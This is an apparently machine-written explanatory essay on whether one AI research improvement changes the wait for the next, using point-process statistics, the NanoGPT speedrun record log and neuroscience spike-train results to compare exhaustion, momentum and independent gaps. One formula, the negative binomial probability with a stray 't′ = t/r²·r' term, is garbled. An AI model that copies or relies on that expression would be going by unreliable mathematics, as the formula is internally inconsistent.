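# Does one AI research improvement change the wait for the next? Independent gaps, exhaustion, momentum and the spread of progress

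## Improvements, gaps and three meanings of "correlated"

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from bigger computers and partly from better methods of building and training models. Researchers find better methods one at a time, such as a training rule that makes models learn faster or a cheaper way to run the same calculation. Each one makes the best available system slightly stronger or cheaper, and weeks or months pass before the next.

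Many forecasts smooth these finds into an exponential curve, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). A smooth curve hides whether one improvement changes the wait for the next, which matters once the finds are treated as separate events. Researchers may make the easy finds first, so that each one leaves the next harder to find (exhaustion). Each find may instead give researchers better tools, so that the next comes sooner (momentum). Or the waits may be independent of each other. These possibilities imply quite different amounts of uncertainty about where AI will stand in a few years.

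People on all sides of the question discuss whether progress is "correlated", but the word can mean at least three claims that don't imply one another. We need a few terms to tell them apart.

### A staircase with dates, gaps and sizes

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, in as little time as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. In four of them an AI agent shares the credit with a human. The first few look like this in the log that Jordan (2024) keeps in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, with the gaps and sizes worked out from his dates and times:

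| Record | Date | Minutes | Gap (days) | Size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45.0 | – | – | starting point |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | 9 | 1.43 | tuned learning rate, new position encoding |
| 3 | 4 Oct 2024 | 24.9 | 120 | 1.26 | Muon, a new rule for updating the model |
| 4 | 11 Oct 2024 | 22.3 | 7 | 1.12 | refinements to Muon |
| 5 | 14 Oct 2024 | 15.2 | 3 | 1.47 | four changes to the model's design |
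| 6 | 18 Oct 2024 | 13.1 | 4 | 1.16 | Muon's extra work shared among the chips |
| 7 | 18 Oct 2024 | 12.0 | 0 | 1.09 | newer version of a software library |
| 8 | 3 Nov 2024 | 10.8 | 16 | 1.11 | separate input and output layers |

An *improvement* is one separate advance that raises the capability of the best system or lowers the cost of reaching a fixed capability. The *gap* is the time between one improvement and the next. The *size* is the factor by which one improvement raises capability. In the speedrun, capability means training speed. Sizes multiply, so the seven steps in the table together make training about 4.2 times as fast. On a plot of capability against time, each improvement is a step up, with its height set by the size and the distance to the next step set by the gap.

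Dates, gaps and sizes describe the past. A forecaster also needs the *rate*, the expected number of improvements per month at a given moment, given what has happened so far. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, an introduction to the mathematics of events in time, calls it the conditional intensity. Write $f(t)$ for the probability density of the next improvement's date, given the history, and $F(t)$ for the probability that it has arrived by time $t$. Then

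$$\lambda(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

Dividing by $1 - F(t)$ limits the calculation to histories in which the improvement hasn't come yet. Rasmussen proves that a rule giving the rate after every possible history determines the whole process. Exhaustion, momentum and independence are therefore all claims about how $\lambda$ depends on the past.

### Constant rates and independent gaps

Suppose a developer makes one improvement every two months on average, each of size 1.2, so that a typical year of six improvements roughly triples capability. The simplest assumption is that its rate stays at 0.5 per month regardless of what has happened. The improvements then form a *Poisson process*, and the chance that a gap lasts longer than $s$ months is $e^{-0.5s}$. About 61% of gaps last longer than a month and 14% longer than four. This exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the time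 since the last improvement doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance of an improvement in the coming month is 39%, whether the last one was yesterday or six months ago.

A *renewal process* keeps the gaps independent but lets them follow any single distribution. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each of the developer's gaps lasts one month or three. The average is still two months, and knowing one gap doesn't help predict another. But elapsed time now matters, because an observer who has already waited a month and a half knows that this gap is a three-month one and that the improvement will arrive in exactly another month and a half.

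Independent gaps can also produce clusters of improvements. If each gap lasts half a month with probability 80% and eight months with probability 20%, the average is again two months, but the staircase now has bursts of quick success with long droughts between them. The chance that the next gap is short is 80% no matter what came before it, so the bursts involve no momentum, though a historian could easily think they do.

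The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, measures this irregularity. It is 1 for the Poisson process, 0.5 for the coin-toss developer and 1.5 for the bursts and droughts. All three developers have independent gaps and the same long-run pace, so a regular or bunched record is not by itself evidence that improvements affect each other.

### Three claims under one word

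"Correlated" progress can mean three things. The first is *serial correlation*, where a long gap tends to be followed by another long gap (positive) or by a short one (negative). The second is that the rate of improvement depends on the *count*, the number of improvements the developer has already made. Exhaustion and momentum, in their simplest forms, are claims about the count. The third, which people often mean, is that a year of fast progress predicts another fast year, or a slow one.

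It's tempting to treat these as one idea. A developer whose rate depends on the count alone shows why that is a mistake. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model AI progress as a staircase of this kind. When all improvements have the same size, the wait after the $n$-th improvement in their model is

$$\tau_n = \frac{e_n}{\lambda_n},$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the rate after $n$ improvements and the $e_n$ are independent exponential draws with mean 1. The number $\lambda_n$ depends on $n$ and on nothing else. Knowing how long one gap lasted therefore gives no information about the next one, and serial correlation is exactly zero.

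Suppose the developer starts at 0.5 improvements per month, and its first success doubles the rate to 1 per month, where it stays. The first gap averages two months and the second averages one. The second gap averages one month whether the first takes a day or a year, so the gaps are independent. But results in successive months are correlated. If the developer had no success in January, the chance of at least one in February is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. If it did have a success in January, the chance is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. If the first success instead halves the rate to 0.25, the chance for February after a successful January drops to 22%, so a success in January makes one in February less likely. The gaps are still independent in this case.

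Independent gaps can add up to dependent months, but only because earlier progress determines which gaps a later month contains. Gap ten has the same expected length in every history. A lucky developer reaches it sooner, so its second year consists of later gaps than an unlucky developer's second year does. Those later gaps are shorter with momentum and longer with exhaustion.

The gaps are strictly independent only if the rate depends on the count alone. In the general version of Li and colleagues' model, improvements vary in size and the rate follows a power of capability. If that power is positive, one large early improvement shortens every later gap. A short second gap is then some evidence that the first improvement was large, and therefore that the third gap will also be short.

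The opposite pattern is also possible. The rate might depend only on the date, for example 0.5 improvements per month in the first year and 1 per month in the second, because a known shipment of chips arrives on 1 January. Rasmussen classes this as an inhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the numbers of improvements in separate periods are independent. The number in the first year doesn't help predict the number in the second, and the count has no effect on the rate. But the gaps between improvements are dependent. If the first gap lasts one month, the next averages almost exactly two months. If the first lasts twelve months, the next averages one month, because the search for the second improvement takes place entirely after the chips arrive.

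| What sets the rate | Does one gap predict the next? | Does the count change the rate? | Does one year predict the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it is constant | no | no | no |
| The count alone | no | yes | yes |
| A known calendar | yes | no | no |

Why, then, does momentum so readily suggest short gaps following short gaps? Probably because people imagine an effect that wears off. Rasmussen gives the standard form, the Hawkes process:

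$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \alpha \sum_{t_i < t} e^{-(t - t_i)}.$$

Each improvement, at its date $t_i$, adds $\alpha$ to the rate, and the boost then fades back towards the base level $\mu$. After a short gap the previous boost is still strong, so the next gap tends to be short too. His counterpart for exhaustion is the self-correcting process, whose rate is $\lambda(t) = e^{\mu t - \alpha N(t)}$, where $N(t)$ is the number of improvements so far. Opportunities build up with time and each improvement uses some of them, so a long gap tends to come before a short one. Both processes produce serial correlation because the next gap depends on when the earlier improvements came, as well as how many there were. A permanent gain in the rate, such as one from a tool that researchers keep for good, need not produce serial correlation.

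### The trap of the trending record

Independence is a claim about many possible histories of a developer, but an analyst usually has only one history, and measures serial correlation by pairing each gap with the next one.

Suppose the gaps between improvements are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 months. Pairing each gap with the next gives (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (5, 6), and the correlation across these pairs is +1. It is also +1 if the gaps run in reverse, from 6 months down to 1, so a research programme that is slowing down has the same correlation as one that is speeding up. This happens because the calculation compares the first gap in each pair with the average of all the first gaps, and the second with the average of all the second gaps. Under any steady trend, both gaps in a pair mostly fall on the same side of their averages.

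Positive serial correlation in a single record therefore can't separate exhaustion from momentum, or even rule out independent gaps. A developer whose rate falls by a tenth with every improvement has strictly independent gaps, but a long record of its work will still tend to show positive serial correlation because the gaps don't all have the same expected length.

A single shift in the rate, without a steady trend, can also make neighbouring gaps correlated. In *A multiple filter test for the detection of rate changes*, Messer and colleagues (2013) analysed a recording of electrical spikes from nerve cells in which the firing rate had changed several times. Over the whole recording, the rank correlation between neighbouring gaps was +0.13, with a p-value below 0.001. When they cut the recording at the points where the rate changed, most of the correlations within the pieces were slightly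 negative and not significantly different from zero. Jordan's log has a similar shift. The second and third records were 120 days apart, and none of the next 18 gaps was longer than 18 days.

Errors in the dates push the other way. If a developer finishes a result on 1 March and announces it on 1 April, the gap before it looks a month too long and the gap after it a month too short. *Identifying Temporal Codes in Spontaneously Active Sensory Neurons* works out the effect for spikes. If the true gaps are independent and every date carries its own random error, the correlation between neighbouring gaps becomes

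$$-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1 + 2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the date errors divided by that of the true gaps. With $\varepsilon = 1$ this is −1/3, and it approaches −1/2 as the errors grow. A trend and a set of late announcements could cancel, so a measured correlation near zero is weak evidence of independence.

A histogram of gap lengths can't show whether the gaps are serially correlated, because it doesn't record their order. *On Firing Rate Estimation for Dependent Interspike Intervals* (2013) gives an example in which every gap has an exponential distribution, as in a Poisson process, but still depends on the gap before it.

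### What counts as one improvement

The list of improvements, taken as given so far, depends on what someone decides to count. Record 5 in the speedrun combines four changes. Records 6 and 7 fall on the same day, and record 7 only adopts a newer version of PyTorch, the library that runs the training. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the records, skips record 7 and treats the step from record 6 to record 8 as one task. Jordan's log therefore has gaps of 0 and 16 days where the benchmark's list has a single gap of 16 days.

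Choices like that change the statistics. Li and colleagues warn that the modeller decides what counts as one "idea", and that joining several exponential waits into one generally gives a wait that is no longer exponential. Suppose the developer makes small finds in a Poisson process at a rate of two per month, and releases a new model whenever it has four of them. Releases come every two months on average. Each gap is the sum of four independent exponential waits, so it follows a gamma distribution with a coefficient of variation of $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. A single exponential wait with the same mean lasts longer than four months 14% of the time, compared with 4% for the merged wait. The share of gaps shorter than half a month falls from 22% to 2%. In general, merging $k$ equal steps divides the coefficient of variation by $\sqrt{k}$.

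The merged gaps are still independent, but the rate is zero just after each release, when all four finds are still to come, and it climbs from there. This pattern comes only from the counting rule, though an outsider could mistake it for a recovery period in which the developer replaces something that the last improvement used up.

Counting only the big finds has no such effect. If each small find has an independent one-in-four chance of being newsworthy, the newsworthy ones also arrive every two months on average, and their gaps are exactly exponential. Two analysts can therefore follow the same research, count the same number of improvements per year, and disagree about how regular progress is, because one groups finds and the other counts only the big ones.

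The unit can also be too narrow for the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that heavy research effort splits into many smaller streams. When progress in one stream can substitute for progress in another, overall capability becomes a sum of many contributions, and its variance falls. Overall progress can therefore be fairly smooth even when the gaps between improvements within one stream, such as optimizer design, are erratic.

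The sizes of improvements have a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing power individual changes save in training small language models. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain over their baseline, an older type of network called an LSTM, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain. An improvement's size thus depends on which others are already in place, so it is safest to measure it against the best system of its day, as the speedrun does.

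Even then, the size of an improvement may change. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The benefit of switching grew with the scale of training. An analyst who counts the Transformer's whole gain at its invention in 2017 will see one very large jump followed by some years of little progress, while an analyst who counts the gain as developers bought the computers to exploit it will see much steadier progress.

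## How dependence between gaps changes the spread of capabilities

After settling what counts as an improvement, a forecaster still has to decide how wide a range of outcomes to allow for. The developer with a constant rate of 0.5 improvements per month makes 18 improvements on average over three years. In a Poisson process the variance of the count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{18}$, or 4.2, and the probability of making between 14 and 22 improvements is about 71%.

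The *dispersion* is the variance of the number of improvements divided by its mean. It is 1 for a Poisson process, and a value above 1 means that outcomes vary more than in a Poisson process with the same average. Queueing theorists use it to describe how unevenly customers arrive, and Whitt and You (2020), in *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion*, use it to predict congestion. Neuroscientists apply it to the electrical spikes of nerve cells, and much of the theory of correlated gaps comes from their work.

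Serial correlation and dependence on the count are separate properties, so they need separate calculations.

### Adding up correlated gaps

Suppose the gaps are *stationary*. Every gap has the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the correlation between a gap and the one $k$ places later is $c_k$ wherever in the sequence we look. The first $n$ improvements take a total time $T_n$, the sum of $n$ gaps, which averages $nm$. Its variance is the sum of the $n$ separate variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. There are $n-k$ pairs that lie $k$ places apart, and each pair enters twice:

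$$\mathrm{Var}(T_n) = s^2\left[n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,c_k\right].$$

If the correlations fall to nearly zero within a few gaps and $n$ is large, then $n-k$ is nearly $n$ for every $k$ where $c_k$ is not negligible. The variance is then about $n s^2(1 + 2C)$, where $C = c_1 + c_2 + \dots$.

A forecaster fixes the date instead of the number of improvements. But the developer has made at least $n$ improvements by date $t$ exactly when $T_n \le t$, so we can translate between the two. The developer expects to make about $t/m$ improvements by date $t$. If they take one month longer than expected, it ends up about $1/m$ improvements short. An error in time therefore becomes an error in the count when we divide by $m$, and the variance becomes

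$$\mathrm{Var}(N(t)) \approx \frac{1}{m^2}\cdot\frac{t}{m}\,s^2(1+2C) = \frac{s^2}{m^3}\,t\,(1+2C).$$

*Onset of negative interspike interval correlations in adapting neurons* (Urdapilleta, 2011) gives this form of the formula for spike counts. Dividing it by the mean count $t/m$ gives a dispersion of $(s/m)^2(1+2C)$. *Patterns of interval correlations in neural oscillators with adaptation* (Schwalger and Lindner, 2013) credits this result to a 1966 book by Cox and Lewis.

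The first factor, $(s/m)^2$, is the squared coefficient of variation. It can change the spread a great deal even when the gaps are independent. After 36 months, the standard deviation is about 2.1 improvements for the coin-toss developer, whose coefficient of variation is 0.5, and about 6.4 for the developer with bursts and droughts, whose coefficient is 1.5.

Serial correlation affects the variance through the second factor, $1+2C$. With $m = s = 2$ months and $t = 36$ months, the variance is $18(1+2C)$.

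| Correlations between gaps | $C$ | Variance of count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 18 | 4.2 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ... | 1 | 54 | 7.3 |
| −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, ... | −1/3 | 6 | 2.4 |

Delays add up when gaps are positively correlated, but a quick gap usually offsets a slow one when the correlation is negative. The average count is $t/m$ in both cases because it does not depend on $C$.

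Nerve cells show both patterns. In Schwalger and Lindner's model, each spike adds to a braking current that then fades. A short gap leaves more of this current in place, so the next gap tends to be long. At high firing rates with a strong braking current, $C$ comes close to −1/2, and Schwalger and Lindner note that sensory cells in weakly electric fish have sums close to this value. $C$ can't go below −1/2, because the variance would become negative. At exactly −1/2, the long-run dispersion is zero, even though individual gaps still vary. *Dynamics and orientation selectivity in a cortical model of rodent V1* describes the opposite feedback, in which a spike in certain simulated cells makes another more likely. The gaps become positively correlated, and the results vary more from trial to trial.

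Feedback of this kind can change $s$ as well as $C$, so we can't tell from a narrow spread alone how much of the narrowing comes from correlation. Urdapilleta separated the two effects by shuffling the gaps, which preserves their lengths but destroys their order. In his simplest model neuron, the brake reduced the variance of the count by the same amount at every firing rate. The reduction came from more regular gaps at low rates and from the order of the gaps at high rates.

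### How late a late date has to be

The straight-line formula is an approximation for late dates, and three years may not be late enough. The error is usually small when gaps are independent. *The Second Order Terms of the Variance Curves* (2013) studies the constant that the formula leaves out. One of its examples uses gaps made of two exponential steps with the same mean. If these gaps average two months, the formula gives a variance of 9 after 36 months. The exact value is 9.06 if counting starts at an improvement and 9.13 if it starts at a random moment.

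Correlation makes the error larger, because the infinite sum includes more pairs than 18 gaps contain. With $n = 18$, the exact expression for $\mathrm{Var}(T_n)$ changes the standard deviation of 7.3 improvements to 7.1, and 2.4 to 2.5. The error is larger when weak correlations persist. If $c_1$ is only 0.1 but each later correlation is 95% of the one before, the infinite sum is 2, which implies a standard deviation of 9.5 improvements. The exact expression gives 6.5.

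The correlations hardly matter over very short periods. The coin-toss developer can't make two improvements within a week, and its chance of making one in a quarter of a month is 1/8. The dispersion over that period is therefore 7/8, close to the Poisson value, although it falls to 1/4 over many years. *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations* (2007) reaches a similar result for correlated spikes, which look like a Poisson process in windows much shorter than the time over which the correlations last. A forecaster could therefore learn little from a few months of data about the spread three years out.

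The formula fails if the correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. *Analysis, Synthesis, and Estimation of Fractal-Rate Stochastic Point Processes* describes processes of this kind, in which the dispersion keeps growing as a power of the window's length. A forecaster then has no long-run value to use, and a spread estimated over one year would be too narrow for ten years, even after scaling it up for the longer period.

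### Rates that follow the count

When the rate depends only on the count, every serial correlation is zero, but the gaps are not stationary, so setting $C = 0$ in the formula would give the wrong answer. We need to track the count directly instead.

Let $\lambda$ be the rate at a given moment, which may differ between histories. In a short time $dt$ the count rises from $N$ to $N+1$ with probability $\lambda\,dt$, and its square rises by $2N+1$. The averages over all histories therefore change as follows:

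$$\frac{d}{dt}E[N] = E[\lambda], \qquad \frac{d}{dt}E[N^2] = E[(2N+1)\lambda].$$

The variance is $E[N^2] - E[N]^2$, and the derivative of $E[N]^2$ is $2E[N]E[\lambda]$. Subtracting gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}(N) = E[\lambda] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(N,\lambda).$$

The first term grows exactly as fast as the mean, so on its own it would keep the dispersion at 1. The second term is positive when histories that are ahead also have higher rates, and so pull further ahead, and negative when they have lower rates. *On the variance to mean ratio for random variables from Markov chains and point processes* (Brown, Hamza and Xia, 1998) gives general criteria for a dispersion above or below 1, which also depend on the rate given the past.

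If the rate depends only on the count and rises with it, the covariance can't be negative, so this kind of momentum can't give a dispersion below 1. Likewise, exhaustion can't give a dispersion above 1 if the rate depends only on the count and falls as it grows. Crawford and Suchard (2013), in *Birth-death processes*, describe a convenient family with rates $\lambda(\gamma+n)^c$, where a positive $c$ makes the distribution wider than Poisson and a negative $c$ makes it narrower.

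The simplest momentum model has a rate of $a + bn$. Each improvement permanently adds $b$ to the rate. The equations above give

$$E[N] = \frac{a}{b}\left(e^{bt}-1\right), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(N) = E[N]\,e^{bt},$$

so the dispersion is $e^{bt}$. The count has a negative binomial distribution, as one can check by setting the death rate to zero in *Parameter estimation for a hidden linear birth and death process with immigration* (2023). With $r = a/b$, the probability of exactly $n$ improvements is

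$$P(N=n) = \binom{n+r-1}{n}e^{-art'}\left(1-e^{-bt}\right)^n, \qquad t' = t/r^2\cdot r.$$

The exponential factor simplifies to $e^{-at}$, the chance of no improvement at all by date $t$.

*Consistency of Hill Estimators in a Linear Preferential Attachment Model* (2017) offers a helpful way to picture the same process. Some improvements arrive spontaneously at the constant rate $a$, and each starts its own growing family of followers. If $b = 0.02$ per month, keeping the mean after 36 months at 18 requires $a = 0.34$. About 12 of the 18 improvements are then spontaneous, and the other 6 are followers. A spontaneous improvement at the very start has a family averaging 2.05 members by month 36, including itself, while one in the last month has hardly any followers. Luck in the first few months therefore affects the total more than luck near the end, which widens the spread.

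For exhaustion, imagine a pool of $K$ ideas, each of which researchers find at rate $b$ independently of the others. After $n$ finds the total rate is $b(K-n)$. Each idea has a chance $p = 1 - e^{-bt}$ of being found by date $t$, so the count is binomial:

$$E[N] = Kp, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(N) = Kp(1-p) = E[N]\,e^{-bt}.$$

The dispersion is $e^{-bt}$. With $b = 0.02$ and $t = 36$, the mean number of ideas found from a pool of 35 is about 18. A developer that finds many ideas early has fewer left to find, which pulls it back towards the others.

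| Model | Expected rate at the start | Expected rate at month 36 | Dispersion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.34 | 0.70 | 2.05 | 6.1 |
| Constant rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Exhaustion | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 3.0 |

The momentum and exhaustion models both average 18 improvements, and the expected rate under momentum is the expected rate under exhaustion run backwards in time. But the standard deviation of the number of improvements is twice as large under momentum.

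Both of these rates are straight lines, but the shape of the curve matters too. In *On variation in birth processes*, Faddy (1990) studied rates that follow one straight line up to a certain count and a steeper or shallower one beyond it. Compared with a process that has the same mean and a rate simply proportional to the count, the steeper continuation gave more variance and the shallower one gave less. He conjectured that this holds for convex and concave rates in general, and Donnelly, Kurtz and Marjoram proved it in *Correlation and variability in birth processes*. Momentum that levels off is therefore less of a worry for a forecaster than momentum that compounds. If the rate climbs steeply enough, the count has no finite mean or variance at a fixed date, and the forecaster has to forecast the date of a runaway instead.

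The direction reverses for a shrinking pool. Faddy reports this result from Ball and Donnelly's proof in *Interparticle correlation in death processes with application to variability in compartmental models*. If the rate falls more than proportionally as ideas run out, for example with the square of the number left, the spread is narrower than in the binomial model with the same mean. If the number of researchers limits the search, so that the rate barely falls until the pool is almost empty, the spread is wider than in the binomial model and can be close to Poisson.

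Some processes keep the spread from growing at all. Cox and Isham (1978) studied a rate that depends on how far the count is from a target that rises steadily with time. Suppose our developer's rate is 0.5 when it is on target, and falls by 0.05 for each improvement it is ahead or rises by 0.05 for each one it is behind. Ignoring the rare histories in which it gets ten improvements ahead and the rate reaches zero, the variance obeys

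$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}(N) = 0.5 - 0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(N).$$

The variance levels off at 5, so the standard deviation is 2.2 after both three and ten years, whereas a constant rate would give 7.7 after ten. In the pool model, by contrast, an early find uses up one idea, but later delays don't fully cancel its effect.

### From improvements to capability

To forecast capability from the number of improvements, we also need their sizes. Sizes multiply, so it is easiest to add their logarithms. Suppose each improvement adds 10%, instead of the 20% used earlier. Then $N$ improvements raise log capability by $N\ln 1.1$, and 18 improvements raise capability 5.6-fold. If the count is one standard deviation, $\sigma$, higher or lower, capability is higher or lower by a factor of $1.1^{\sigma}$.

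| Model | One standard deviation | Range of capability, start = 1 | Mean capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | factor of 1.79 | 3.1 to 9.9 | 6.7 |
| Constant rate | factor of 1.50 | 3.7 to 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Exhaustion | factor of 1.33 | 4.2 to 7.4 | 5.8 |

With improvements of 20%, the factors would be 3.0, 2.2 and 1.7, so the choice of model matters more when improvements are larger. The mean capability differs between the models even though the mean count is the same. This is because capability grows exponentially with the count, so six extra improvements raise capability by more than six fewer reduce it.

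Real improvements vary in size. Let $X$ be the log size of one improvement, with sizes independent of each other and of the count. If the count is known to be $N$, log capability has mean $N E[X]$ and variance $N\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Averaging that variance over the possible counts, and adding the variance of the mean, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log \text{capability}) = E[N]\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(N)\,E[X]^2.$$

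Whitt and You give the same decomposition for queues, where customers arrive at random and each brings a random amount of work. Dividing both sides by $E[N]E[X]^2$ gives their form, in which the total dispersion is the dispersion of the count plus the squared coefficient of variation of the sizes.

Random sizes therefore add the same amount to every model. For the first seven steps of the NanoGPT speedrun, the squared coefficient of variation of the log sizes is about 0.4. That is a small sample from one contest, but using it changes the factors to 1.88 for momentum, 1.61 for a constant rate and 1.46 for exhaustion. If a few huge breakthroughs dominated progress and the squared coefficient of variation were 10, the standard deviation of log capability under momentum would be only 7% larger than under exhaustion. A forecaster would then learn more by studying the sizes than the gaps.

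The formula also assumes that the sizes of improvements don't depend on how many there are, which might not hold if ideas are running out. Suppose improvements keep arriving at a constant rate, but each has a log size 3% smaller than the last. If the first 18 together still raise capability 5.6-fold, one standard deviation is a factor of roughly 1.35. That spread is almost as narrow as in the pool model, even though the gaps don't get longer on average.

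### When the mean is free to move

The comparisons of standard deviations depend on holding the mean fixed, but the dispersions $e^{bt}$ and $e^{-bt}$ don't. If the developer starts at 0.5 improvements per month and each one adds 0.02 to the rate, the mean after 36 months is 26 improvements and the standard deviation is 7.4. If it starts at the same rate with a pool of 25 ideas, the mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 2.5. Part of the difference in standard deviation comes from the different means.

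A developer with momentum can even have a smaller spread than one with a constant rate. With the same momentum but a starting rate of 0.1 improvements per month, a developer makes about 5 improvements in three years, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The standard deviation for a constant rate of 0.5 is higher, at 4.2, though the developer with momentum still has twice the dispersion. The claim that momentum widens the spread therefore applies to forecasts with the same average. Someone who adopts momentum because it fits recent progress better will usually change the average as well.

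### Wide exhaustion and narrow momentum

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows how many ideas are in the pool, but no one knows this for AI research. Suppose the pool holds either 20 or 50 ideas, with equal probability, and researchers find each idea at a rate of 0.02 per month. Exhaustion slows discovery in both cases. After 36 months, the expected number of ideas found is about 10 with the small pool and 26 with the large one.

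To combine the cases, we use the law of total variance, the same rule that gave the formula for random sizes. *Single-server queues under overdispersion in the heavy-traffic regime* (2019) applies it to customers whose arrival rate is itself random. For an uncertain pool it gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = p(1-p)\,E[K] + p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(K).$$

The first term is 8.7 and the second is 59.3, so the standard deviation is 8.2 improvements, larger than the 6.1 under momentum. The mean is still 18. Each find lowers the rate of later ones, which narrows the spread, but the forecaster's uncertainty about the pool widens it by more.

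The forecaster initially estimates a rate of 0.70 improvements per month. If researchers make four improvements in the first year, the pool is almost certainly the small one, and the estimate falls to 0.34. If they make ten, the pool is almost certainly the large one, and the estimate rises to 0.79, even though ten ideas have been used up. Early successes look like momentum because they are evidence that the pool is large. They would also be evidence about any other unknown that affects the rate for the whole period.

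Dividing the variance by the mean gives a simple test:

$$\text{dispersion} = 1 + p\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(K)}{E[K]} - 1\right).$$

Exhaustion narrows the spread relative to Poisson only if the variance of the pool's size is smaller than its mean. For a pool that averages 35 ideas, the forecaster's uncertainty about its size would need a standard deviation below 5.9. If the size itself has a Poisson distribution, the narrowing from exhaustion and the widening from uncertainty about the size cancel exactly. The number of ideas found then doesn't help predict how many are left or when the next will be found, and the finds form a Poisson process whose rate declines on a schedule known in advance.

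Momentum can also leave the spread no wider if the improvements are regular enough. Suppose small finds follow the momentum model with $b = 0.02$ and average 72 over three years, and the developer releases a new system after every fourth find. The dispersion of the finds is 2.05, as before. Grouping them by four divides the variance by 16 and the mean by 4, so the dispersion of the releases is about 0.51. The releases have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 3.0, almost exactly the same as with the pool of 35 ideas.

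We therefore can't infer the cause of the spread from the spread at a single date. Crawford and Suchard report a stronger result from Faddy, that a process whose rate depends only on the count can reproduce any probability distribution of counts if the rates are chosen suitably. An outsider who saw the narrow spread of releases could fit an exhaustion model to it perfectly, even if each find inside the company was making the next one come sooner.

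## The argument that progress uses up the easy improvements

We can't read the cause of a spread off its width, so the case for exhaustion has to rest on how research works. The argument has four steps:

1. At any time, only a limited number of improvements are within reach.
2. Researchers tend to find the easier ones first.
3. Finding one doesn't bring enough new ones within reach to replace it.
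4. So each improvement lowers the rate of later ones, for a given amount of research effort.

The qualification about effort matters because a developer that keeps hiring may hold its pace while its ideas run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two opposing forces on AI software progress. The easy improvements get used up, but better AI helps with AI research.

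### Emptying a pool

In the pool model described earlier, all $K$ ideas are equally easy to find. Real ideas differ in difficulty, which makes the rate fall more steeply because the easy ones tend to be found first, even if nobody deliberately chooses them. Suppose the developer has ten easy ideas, each of which it finds at a rate of 0.04 per month, and ten hard ones at 0.01 each. The total rate starts at 0.5 per month, as before. After three years the developer has found on average 7.6 of the easy ideas and 3.0 of the hard ones, and its rate has fallen to 0.16. With twenty equally difficult ideas and the same starting rate, the rate after the same number of finds would be 0.23.

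Developers also choose which projects to work on. In *How to think about AI progress*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people finish the easier, shorter projects first, and that what remains can be pretty slow. Some of that slowness comes from the length of the remaining projects. If a developer starts six projects on the same day, and they take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 months, the gap between results doubles each time, from 1 month to 16, even though no project delays another.

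However, a ranking of problems by difficulty can quickly go out of date when the tools change. Cowen's examples of very difficult problems included mathematics olympiad problems. About a year later, Li and colleagues report, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. The maintainers withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, and Li and colleagues warn against counting manuscripts as certified breakthroughs.

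The pool model also assumes that good ideas run out faster than duds. A developer might instead have a list of 1,000 candidate changes, of which 35 work, and test them in random order, crossing each one off whether it works or not. After 500 tests, the developer has found 17.5 good ideas on average, and 17.5 remain among the 500 untested candidates. The next test still has a 3.5% chance of success because the duds have run out as fast as the good ideas, so on average progress doesn't slow until the list ends.

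But a lucky developer that has found 25 improvements has only 10 left, so its next test has a 2% chance of success, while an unlucky one that has found 10 has a 5% chance. Each find lowers the success rate below what it would have been without that find. The dispersion after 500 tests is 0.48, about the same as in the earlier pool of 35 ideas. So exhaustion can narrow the spread without slowing average progress. For the average to slow too, researchers must either test the most promising candidates first or learn little from their failures, for example because a failed change might still work with other settings.

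### Beating the best so far

A new method is useful only if it beats the best existing one. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes applied research as repeated draws from a fixed distribution of possible techniques, in which only the best draw so far matters. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) uses the same approach to explain patents. In Kortum's model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product.

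Take $n$ independent trials from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best of the $n$, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is $1/n$. The expected number of records is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577.$$

A hundred trials give about 5.2 records on average, and ten thousand give only 9.8. This holds for any continuous distribution, whatever its shape.

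The waits between records grow quickly. After a record at trial $n$, the probability of no new record by trial $m$ is $n/m$, because that is the probability that the best of the first $m$ trials is among the first $n$. So half the time the developer has to at least double its total number of trials before it sets another record, and the average wait, counted in trials, is infinite.

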